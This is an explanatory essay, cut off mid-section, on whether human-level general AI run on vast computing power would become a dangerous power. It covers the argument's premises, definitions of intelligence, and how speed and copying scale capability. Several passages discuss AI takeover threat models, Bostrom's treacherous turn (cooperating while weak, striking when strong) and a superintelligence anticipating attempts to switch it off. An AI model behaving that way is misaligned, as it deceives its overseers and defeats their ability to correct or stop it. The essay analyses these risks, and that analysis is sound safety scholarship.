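# Would human-level general AI become a dangerous power when run on large amounts of computing?

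## What is the argument that general AI plus computing power is dangerous?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that adapts to novel situations about as well as a capable human does. One argument that it would be dangerous assumes only human-level ability and a lot of computing power, whereas much of the writing on AGI's dangers concerns later machines far smarter than any person. An AGI would be a program, so anyone with enough hardware could run many copies of it at great speed. Even if each copy were no more capable than a competent office worker, fifty million copies working around the clock toward a single goal would be more like a foreign power. If that goal were hostile, it is far from clear that the rest of the world could stop them.

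The argument is that general ability becomes dangerous when combined with large amounts of computing power, though neither is especially alarming alone. A single human-level AI would be like one adaptable worker, and a warehouse of chips running a chess program would only play chess very well.

### The terms of the argument

The chess program is an example of narrow AI, which does the kind of task its designers built it for and little else. The essay *Why the development of artificial general intelligence could be the most dangerous* draws the usual contrast with AGI, which would adapt to new situations and learn from them with roughly human flexibility. It also describes AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, a requirement no individual human meets. The argument needs only the adaptability, which researchers define formally in several competing ways.

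The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers also distinguished speed from intelligence, so a mind that ran a thousand times faster but was otherwise unchanged would not count as more intelligent. On that usage, speed alone does not make an AGI a superintelligence, however much work it does.

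Computing power, or compute, depends on how many chips are available and how many arithmetic operations they can carry out. One operation is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training is the computation that produces a model, and developers pay for it once per model. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, and someone pays for it at every use. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

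Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of a word long, so the output of a given stock of chips is measured in tokens per second. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as a browser or a command line. The argument concerns agents because a program that only answers questions needs someone else to act on its answers.

### Four premises

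The steps of the argument are easier to test when they stand apart:

1. A system with human-level adaptability can learn to do what a person working at a computer can do.
2. The system is software, so compute buys more speed, more copies and longer thought.
3. Enough speed, copies and thought outweigh the people who would resist.
4. Something directs the system to harm, whether its own aims or its owner's.

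The first premise is narrower than the term "human-level AI" suggests, because it excludes physical work. It still covers programming, trading, research, negotiation and hiring people to do physical work. The premise also concerns the ability to learn such work. A system that adapts as well as a person may still need practice and feedback before it can do a job, as a new employee does.

The second premise, large amounts of computing power, changes the economics. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the first very intelligent machine would be very expensive to train and the next one very cheap, because the contents of its memory can be copied quickly from one machine to another. Human expertise can't be copied this way, so every surgeon has to go through medical school. More computing power can also let a model reason for longer. Bengio, Clare and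 colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science when models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

The third premise turns a productive workforce into a threat, and it compares the power of the AI workers with that of the people opposing them. Those people have armies, computers of their own and physical possession of the data centres. A very large number of AI workers might therefore transform an economy and still lose a fight, and the first two premises do not settle whether they would win.

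If all three hold, then a dangerous power would exist, meaning a capacity large enough to cause a catastrophe despite human resistance if someone or something directed it to that end. It does not follow from this alone that anyone should expect a catastrophe.

### A capacity and an expected harm

According to Chalmers, someone who has the capacity to do a thing will do it given sufficient motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A capacity can therefore go unused for lack of motive or lack of opportunity. The fourth premise supplies the motive. Opportunity is a harder case because, as Chalmers admits, the line between a capacity that circumstances block and one that is absent is blurry. An AI with no network access and no money could fall on either side of it.

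Written as probabilities, the point is that

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous power exists) × P(something directs it to catastrophe, given that it exists),

on the simplifying assumption that such a power, once directed, succeeds. A reader who gives the first factor 50 percent and the second 2 percent should expect catastrophe with a probability of 1 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how two people can agree entirely about the power and differ enormously about the risk. The second factor is also not a single throw of the dice. If the chance of hostile direction were 1 percent in each year, and independent from year to year, it would come to about 26 percent over thirty years. A dangerous power that persists, in many hands, therefore needs a very low annual rate of bad direction to be tolerable.

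The fourth premise can come true in two different ways. In one, the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the step from superintelligence to risk requires assuming that great intelligence does not bring benevolence, contrary to a Kantian tradition on which better reasoners also understand morality better and act on it more. For human-level AI this assumption is very easy to accept, because many humans reason at that level and have not been benevolent. The premise also does not require a machine with feelings. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, answered that objection by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

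In the other, the system does exactly what its owner wants, and the owner wants something terrible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states will demand AI that serves their own interests, that states which don't put power first will probably lose influence to those that do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. Making AI obedient would prevent only the first kind of danger.

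In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of instances of one model, running on the resources used to train it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser faced with 50 million such geniuses. He lists the country's own intentions, its use by terrorists, and its use by a dictator or rogue company as separate worries. Amodei writes that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he considers whether it would choose to the key question.

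### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of a runaway machine intelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

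By 1962 Good had outlined how engineers might build a machine that could design its own successor. They would first build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also argued that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow, whereas machines could be linked so closely that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

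The most quoted version of the argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves this condition out when quoting Good, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (The Decoder's version) includes it. The abstract of Good's paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

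Ray Solomonoff's essay of 1985 is less famous and closer to the argument from quantity. Solomonoff put the number of scientists and engineers who advance computer science at several thousand, and proposed to match them with ten thousand duplicates of one machine of about human ability. A small model shows what might happen next. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

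dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

The first equation describes how money adds researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computing cheaper. A is set so that a community of constant size 1 doubles x every four years. Because each quantity speeds the growth of the other, c goes to infinity in a finite time, about eleven years when R is 0.1. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down and settled for a growth factor of at least 100. The second equation is doubtful because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however many there already are and however long their experiments take. The model doesn't require any single machine to be a genius, because the growth comes from the number of machines.

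Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) stated the older argument most fully. The summary in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes the book's best-known comparison, that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and human fate might come to depend on machines in the same way. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes one thesis about capacity, that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth under its control. It lists the theses about goals separately, including the orthogonality thesis, that a system's cognitive abilities do not determine its final goals. Bostrom also explained why an AI's record of good behavior might prove little. The extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong,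 a pattern Bostrom named the treacherous turn.

In Bostrom's version of the argument, the machine prevails because it is smarter than everyone. In a version that has circulated since the early 2020s, each AI has roughly human skills, and the AIs' advantage comes from their numbers, speed and resources. This version doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require a lot of hardware and close coordination among the copies, and people might notice and restrict both.

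AI may stay at human level only briefly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues that weak AIs will show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives one reason, which is that a model that learns by imitation draws on almost all written text rather than on one person. If the human-level stage is short, the argument from quantity works best as a lower bound on the danger. If human-level AI run on large amounts of computing would already be a dangerous power, a more capable AI on the same hardware would hardly be less dangerous.

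### Who disputes which premise

MIRI accepts the whole argument as applied to superintelligence, and expects human extinction if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Amodei agrees that the AI would be powerful and disputes only that this power would certainly be misused. He rejects both the view that trained models could never turn dangerous unprompted and the view that training inevitably makes them seek power. People who doubt the first premise can point to what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" performance, in which a system excels at hard tasks but fails at simpler ones. On the second premise, Good himself wondered in 1962 whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as companies and countries can. The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the third premise because he expects personal AI assistants to filter out hostile persuasion and breakthroughs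 to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the related hope that people could switch off a threatening system, and replies that a superintelligence would anticipate the attempt. Defenders of the human-level version cannot use that reply unchanged, because it depends on the AI having superior foresight.

LeCun's position comes from a podcast interview. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed it along with others from the same podcast, which is a narrow sample of opinion, using language models to break each speaker's reasoning into premises. The paper found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims. It also compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks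 permanent control of such systems is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

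## What does it mean to define AGI by adaptation to novel situations?

Defining AGI by adaptation means judging a system by how well it handles tasks that nobody prepared it for. The main alternative is to judge it by what it can already do, whether on exams or in paid work. The two approaches usually give the same result for people, who learn most of their skills, but different results for machines. They also differ in whether they treat computing power as part of a system's intelligence or as something its owner adds to it.

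Ben Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, lists several meanings of "Artificial General Intelligence", from a rough resemblance to human intelligence to an ability to carry lessons into very different contexts. He chose the phrase as the title of a 2005 book and later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. These meanings reflect an older disagreement about the goal of AI. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1968 that AI meant getting machines to do things that would take intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, thought machines should do tasks they have never seen before. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes both and complains that researchers have mostly measured skill at known tasks while hoping for adaptability.

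### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define intelligence for any system at all, including dogs, robots and chatbots. Their informal definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version has an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. Nearly any game, puzzle or job fits this scheme, since whoever designs the environment decides what earns the reward. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

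Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a random string of that length has no short description.
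- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousand times less.

The weights are meant to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate why a single success or failure proves little. In their example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and the player gets the note for every yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who says no would then survive by luck. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the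 basis for the weights.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels in only one environment, which counts for little in the score, and fails in almost all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. They also note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

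Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition and leave designing a practical test for later. They also acknowledge that Υ ignores an agent's inner workings, so an agent would have the same Υ whether it earned its rewards with a brilliant algorithm or an impossibly large table of stored answers.

### Adaptation under scarcity

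Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang contrasts this with ordinary computation, in which an engineer specifies the output for each input, finds a procedure that produces it, and runs the procedure. People often face problems they can't solve this way, because the problem is ill-defined, nobody knows a procedure, or the known procedure would take far too long. They manage anyway, if imperfectly, and Wang thinks this is what intelligence is for.

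Wang describes this scarcity as three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its own memory and processing time. It works in real time, which means new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value as it gets later. It is also open, so it has to respond reasonably to tasks beyond its present skills and to information that contradicts its beliefs.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean an attempt to adapt, which need not succeed. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience is adapting even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers Wang's definition among those closest to a consensus. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, proposes that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people talk about clever animals or human experts.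 This proposal is fairly strong when the concern is danger, since an AI that always adapted but never succeeded would threaten nobody. An argument about danger therefore has to add a standard of success, such as adapting about as well as a capable person does.

*The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) distinguishes skill from intelligence using a system's score on some set of problems at time t, S(t), and the rate at which that score changes, S′(t). Wang calls S skill or expertise and reserves "intelligence" for S′. A conventional program has a constant S, so S′ is zero however high the score. In machine learning as engineers usually practise it, S rises during training and then levels off, so S′ falls towards zero. An adaptive system keeps improving with experience. A high score is decent evidence of fast learning in people, because they start life with similar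 abilities, but it is no evidence of fast learning in computers unless one knows where each system started.

Wang also doubts that superintelligence means much on this account. If intelligence is a set of principles for coping with scarcity, a machine that follows them may be more powerful than people at certain problems, but it does not have a higher level of intelligence. The argument from quantity does not depend on machines reaching a higher level.

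### Learning from little information

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can make a system skilled by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on enormous amounts of data. Neither method requires the system to be good at handling anything new. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations and responds to each new one by looking up the nearest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game but would still have almost no ability to generalise.

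OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, shows why adaptation to novel situations matters when judging how dangerous an AI would be. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. People resisting a hostile AI would likewise look for situations that its training had not covered, so high scores on familiar tasks are a poor guide to how such a contest would go. The example is old and is not evidence of how brittle later systems are.

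Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

In full, the intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is the average, over all tasks T in the scope, of

ω · θ · Σ P(C) · GD / (P + E).

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of solving it. The sum runs over every curriculum C, meaning every course of training, that brings the system up to that level. P(C) is the probability of that curriculum, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time loses marks. The other three quantities are all fractions of the shortest program that solves the task:

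- P, the priors, is the fraction that the system contains before training starts.
- E, the experience, adds up the relevant information that training offers and that is still new to the system. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same information many times.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the fraction still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also works perfectly afterwards, GD is zero.

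Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a small example. Suppose the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The very short rule "true if the number is positive" fits both, but it fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would be longer, but it would label the new point correctly. Preparing for new situations therefore means keeping information that past tasks did not require.

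### Software, bodies and surroundings

Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks it is a mistake to rate software by itself, as both formulas do. He writes success as f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the software, f2 is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f3 is the environment that determines whether that behaviour succeeds. The same software can therefore succeed with one combination of hardware and environment and fail with another.

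The problem also affects the mathematics, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on which universal computer runs the programs. Bennett notes that a suitable choice of computer can make any agent optimal on Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter admit that this choice can change how agents rank. They suggest allowing only simple universal computers, and expect the remaining effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

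Bennett builds on Wang's definition and compares whole systems, including their hardware. System A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and some others. The comparison covers both sample efficiency, which is how few examples a system needs, and energy efficiency. Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. The argument from quantity requires only a system as capable as a competent office worker, so a system might satisfy that argument's first premise without being an AGI in Bennett's sense.

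### Two learners with the same score

Suppose two systems reach the same score on a new game, one after 10 tries and the other after 10 million. A test of final skill would not measure this difference.

On Legg and Hutter's account, the result depends on when the game gives rewards. Suppose a win on try k earns a reward of 1/(k(k+1)), so that winning every try in an endless series would earn a total of 1. Suppose also that each system loses every try until it has learned the game and wins every try after that. The fast learner then earns 1/11 (about 0.09), and the slow one about 0.0000001. If the game instead began with ten million unrewarded practice tries, both would earn the same total. Any one game also has little weight in the sum over environments, so the fast learner scores as clearly more intelligent only if it tends to learn fast in other environments too.

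Chollet's formula gives the fast learner a higher score if both learners began with the same knowledge. In an invented example, the value and the skill are each 1, the priors are 0.2 and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. If the fast learner takes in the missing information almost at once, its experience is 0.8 and it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The slow learner has to see the same lessons many times before it learns them. If its experience comes to 79.8, it scores 0.5/80, or about 0.006. The gap is far smaller than a million to one because tries that offer no relevant information do not count as experience.

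The slow learner, which had to work the game out for itself, would instead rank higher if the fast system's designers had written 99.9 percent of the winning strategy into it beforehand. The fast system's priors would then be 0.999, which leaves at most 0.001 for generalization difficulty, so it could score no more than about 0.001.

Wang would want to know how each score rose over time, and from what starting point. If both systems started from nothing, the fast one adapts faster. The real-time condition also matters, because at one minute per try, ten million tries take about 19 years, and by then the answer may be worthless. Wang would also care whether each system keeps learning after training. If the slow system doesn't, it cannot adapt to a change in the rules, however well it plays.

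Suppose the tasks have the form "reach this score within n tries". The fast learner completes every task where n is at least 10, while the slow learner completes only those where n is at least ten million, so on Bennett's account the fast learner is more adaptable on these tasks. But if the fast learner used vastly more energy, there might be tasks with a tight energy limit that only the slow learner could complete. Neither learner's set of tasks would then contain the other's, so neither would count as more adaptable.

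### Definitions by performance and economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthony Aguirre's definition also requires autonomy. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this standard into ten equally weighted abilities based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence.

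These definitions take some account of adaptation. Morris and colleagues say a general system should be able to learn new skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues include on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory. Performance definitions also have the advantage of being checkable. An employer can find out whether a system does the accounts correctly, whereas nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, because it too relies on algorithmic complexity.

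Their weakness is that they rely on an inference that holds for people but not for machines. Chollet observes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, but the same skill in a machine doesn't show that it has this ability. Legg and Hutter had made a similar point in 2007 against using IQ tests for machines. Such tests work only if the subject is not just a bundle of special routines for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume of a human or even an ape but not of a computer. A broader battery of tests is harder to pass with special routines, but not impossible, particularly if developers know in advance what the tests will cover.

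### Computing power as a separate factor

Suppose a system's owner runs the same program on ten times as many chips. Whether the system has become more intelligent depends on how we define intelligence.

| Account | What it measures | The same program on more chips is... |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward across all environments | more intelligent, if it earns more reward |
| Wang | Adaptation within limited means | equally intelligent, with more to work with |
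| Chollet | Skill gained from a given amount of information | equally intelligent, unless it now learns more from the same information |
| Bennett | Tasks completed, with attention to speed and energy | in effect a new system, since hardware is part of it |
| Performance definitions | Results on tests or in jobs | more intelligent, if its results improve |

Legg and Hutter argue against including resource limits in the definition of intelligence. They say that if nature imposes such limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and that if nature doesn't, it would be odd to deny that an extremely powerful future machine was intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

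Wang answers in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that a theory can idealise so much that it no longer accurately describes its subject. Systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) supports Wang's position and defines intelligence as a capacity that always operates within finite energy, time and memory.

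The dispute is partly about words. Legg and Hutter themselves recognise an "efficiency of intelligence", meaning the intelligence an agent achieves per unit of computation. As a rough scheme,

performance = adaptability × computing power.

Legg and Hutter use "intelligence" for the left-hand side, as performance definitions do, while Wang uses it for the first factor on the right. The factors are multiplied because neither achieves much alone. The equation is not an exact law, because doubling the chips may fall well short of doubling the performance.

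Whether more computation makes a system more intelligent is less clear under Chollet's definition than under Wang's. Chollet says a definition could include efficiency in computation, time and energy, but his formula leaves these out and counts only the information a system uses. A developer therefore cannot raise a system's intelligence by adding data, but might be able to raise it by adding computation, if heavy calculation lets the system learn more from each example. Running a system faster or copying it does not make it more intelligent by this measure. A thousand copies of a learner do a thousand times the work, but each still needs as many examples to learn a game. Longer thought is harder to classify, since it may improve both the work and the learning.

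A test can separate the two factors. In *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, Xu and Ren (2022) propose placing AI systems in artificially generated worlds whose rules of cause and effect partly change over time, so that developers cannot program in the answers. A system scores lower the more observations and time it needs to solve a problem. Xu and Ren record memory and computation separately, and would use them to adjust the scores to compare different designs more fairly.

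The argument that general AI plus computing power is dangerous includes computing power twice unless the definition of AGI separates a system's ability from the hardware it runs on. One laboratory might announce AGI because its system outperforms most workers when it has an entire data centre to itself. That system already uses the data centre, so there is little hardware left to add. A second laboratory might have a system that learns about as well as a person and runs on a single machine. Both could truthfully claim AGI under some definition, but the second laboratory could fill a data centre with copies the next day.

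People who have to deal with a running system are affected by its overall capability, so for them it makes sense to ignore its inner workings, as Legg and Hutter do. Separating adaptability from computing power is mainly useful for prediction, because making a program more adaptable takes research, while giving it more computing power may only require buying more chips.

### Is there such a thing as human-level generality?

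Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a theoretical definition. People differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or fixed budget of resources on which to compare them with machines. People also aren't general in any strict sense, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. Majumdar concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison.

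Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they are bad at finding the longest one and can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions. He concludes that researchers have to state the scope of any measure of intelligence, and that for now they can meaningfully approach only tasks relevant to humans. A fair comparison would fix the tasks, the level of skill and the prior knowledge, and count how much experience each side needs to reach that level.

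An imprecise baseline barely weakens the argument about danger, because the argument doesn't depend on the exact human average. If fifty million copies of a good accountant would be dangerous, fifty million copies of a slightly worse one would almost certainly be dangerous too.

Goertzel objects to "human-level" for another reason. He thinks that by the time a machine could match people in every domain, it would be vastly superhuman in some of them. He prefers "human-capable", which means at least as good as people in each major aspect of human intelligence. This makes human ability a minimum, but the test may be too strict for assessing danger. A system with one serious weakness, such as a poor sense of humour, would fail it and might still do a great deal of damage.

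A mathematical objection goes further and questions whether any system can be general. The "no free lunch" theorem states that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which does not weight all environments equally. Chollet takes the theorem as a reason to specify the range of problems a system is meant to handle. Most of the problems the theorem averages over have no structure that anyone could learn, and they never come up in work such as military command or accounting.

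In Majumdar's proposal, the claim that an agent is an AGI is defined only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system no longer count as an AGI.

Any pass mark creates some fragility of this kind, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 percent of tasks to count as an AGI, and it succeeds on exactly 95 percent. If we replace one task in a thousand, swapping one that it passes for one that it fails, it no longer counts as an AGI, though its success rate has only fallen to 94.9 percent. In general, if performance lies between 0 and 1, moving a fraction ε of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most ε. Danger depends on the system's ability, which may barely change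 when it gains or loses the AGI label.

But human opponents would go beyond small changes and try to steer the contest towards what Majumdar calls a cliff set, a group of tasks on which the system's performance collapses. The Dota players found one within days. How long such a weakness lasts depends on whether the system can learn from being beaten, so its ability to adapt is a better guide to its prospects in a conflict than its average score.

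Majumdar further proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI, and that this limit also applies when a system judges itself. Similar limits apply to nearly every interesting property of what programs do, yet engineers still learn a lot from testing software. The theorem does not rule out good evidence about whether a system is an AGI, or proofs about particular systems.

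For an argument about computing power, the budget B is the most useful item on Majumdar's list. It covers computation, memory, training examples, time and the use of outside tools, and the same agent can meet the standard on one budget and miss it on a smaller one. We therefore can't say whether a system is an AGI until someone states how much hardware each copy gets. If a system needs a whole data centre to adapt as well as one person, the data centre holds one worker, but if it needs only one chip, the data centre holds as many workers as it has chips.

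## What does more computing power add to a human-level mind?

With more computing power, a human-level AI can run faster, think for longer and run as more copies. The copies can also pool what they learn, which separate people can do only slowly. How much each of these helps depends on the work.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice can't do, much as people do things that other animals can't. Running an AI faster moves it towards the speed form, and copying it moves it towards the collective form. It is much less clear that computing power alone could produce the quality form.

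Bostrom counts a group as a collective superintelligence only if it vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. A few thousand AIs that together did the work of a good engineering firm would not qualify.

### Running faster

A mind running at 50 times human speed would do a year of human thinking in about a week (365 ÷ 50 = 7.3 days). The outside world would seem very slow to it. A ten-minute phone call would take up more than eight hours of its thinking time.

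Speed helps much less when the work involves waiting. Suppose a project needs 100 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for laboratory results. At 50 times human speed, it takes

100/50 + 100 = 102 days,

compared with 200 days for a person. Even an infinitely fast mind would need 100 days.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to a hypothetical 36-month research project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that automation could speed up, and 3 months of biological processes that nothing could speed up. If a future AI made the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including the 3 months of biological processes. If the AI sped up only the mental work, the project would take a little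 over a year. Eight senior biomedical researchers reviewed these speed-ups, and nearly all thought the figures for designing and carrying out experiments were too high.

Institutions also slow research. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and 91 to 639 days between submitting a paper to a journal and its publication. An AI secretly developing a weapon would still have to wait for cells to grow, but it would skip both of these delays, so ordinary research is a somewhat misleading guide to how fast a hostile project could go.

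A fast mind could also use its spare time to plan better experiments. In the 200-day project, once the thinking takes only 2 days, further speed can save at most 2 more days. If more careful planning halved the 100 days of laboratory waiting, it would save 50 days.

### Running more copies

Copies of an AI are quick to make, but one running copy probably isn't comparable to one person, according to *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* on the website If Anyone Builds It. This makes it harder to count AI workers.

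The copies have to divide the work between them, and some work doesn't divide. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up as

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N),

where p is the share of the work that copies can do side by side and N is the number of copies. If p is 90 percent, ten copies finish about 5.3 times sooner than one, and a hundred copies about 9.2 times sooner. A million copies still don't quite reach ten times, because one copy has to do the remaining tenth of the work in sequence.

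*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to people who direct AI agents, and treats the human judgement that novel problems require as the part of the work that can't be divided. A human-level AI would remove that bottleneck because, by definition, it can adapt to novelty, but steps that depend on one another would still have to be done in order.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such steps with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at once. In a hard one, each square depends on the others, so extra people help little. The paper argues that much reasoning, planning and physical simulation resembles the hard puzzle. Its argument relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption in complexity theory, and it concerns the worst cases. Many individual problems may have parallel shortcuts, or approximate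 answers that are good enough.

Speed and copies therefore complement each other. If a million copies each ran at 50 times human speed, the tenth of the job that can't be divided among them would also go 50 times faster, as long as it consisted of thinking. The whole job could then go up to about 500 times faster, instead of 10.

Amdahl's law leaves out communication overhead, which the software engineer Fred Brooks emphasised in 1975. If every member of a team must talk to every other, a team of n needs n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for ten members and about half a million for a thousand. Human organisations avoid most of this overhead with managers and departments, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that a fixed structure also limits it in teams of AI agents.

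Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law describes using the extra computing power to do more work in the same time. A million copies can write a million reports in the time one copy takes to write one, even though they can't finish a single report a million times faster. This is often the more worrying possibility, because a search for one unlocked door among a million takes many attempts but little coordination.

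### Thinking for longer

An AI can spend more computing power on one problem by reasoning at greater length, or by making several attempts and choosing the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

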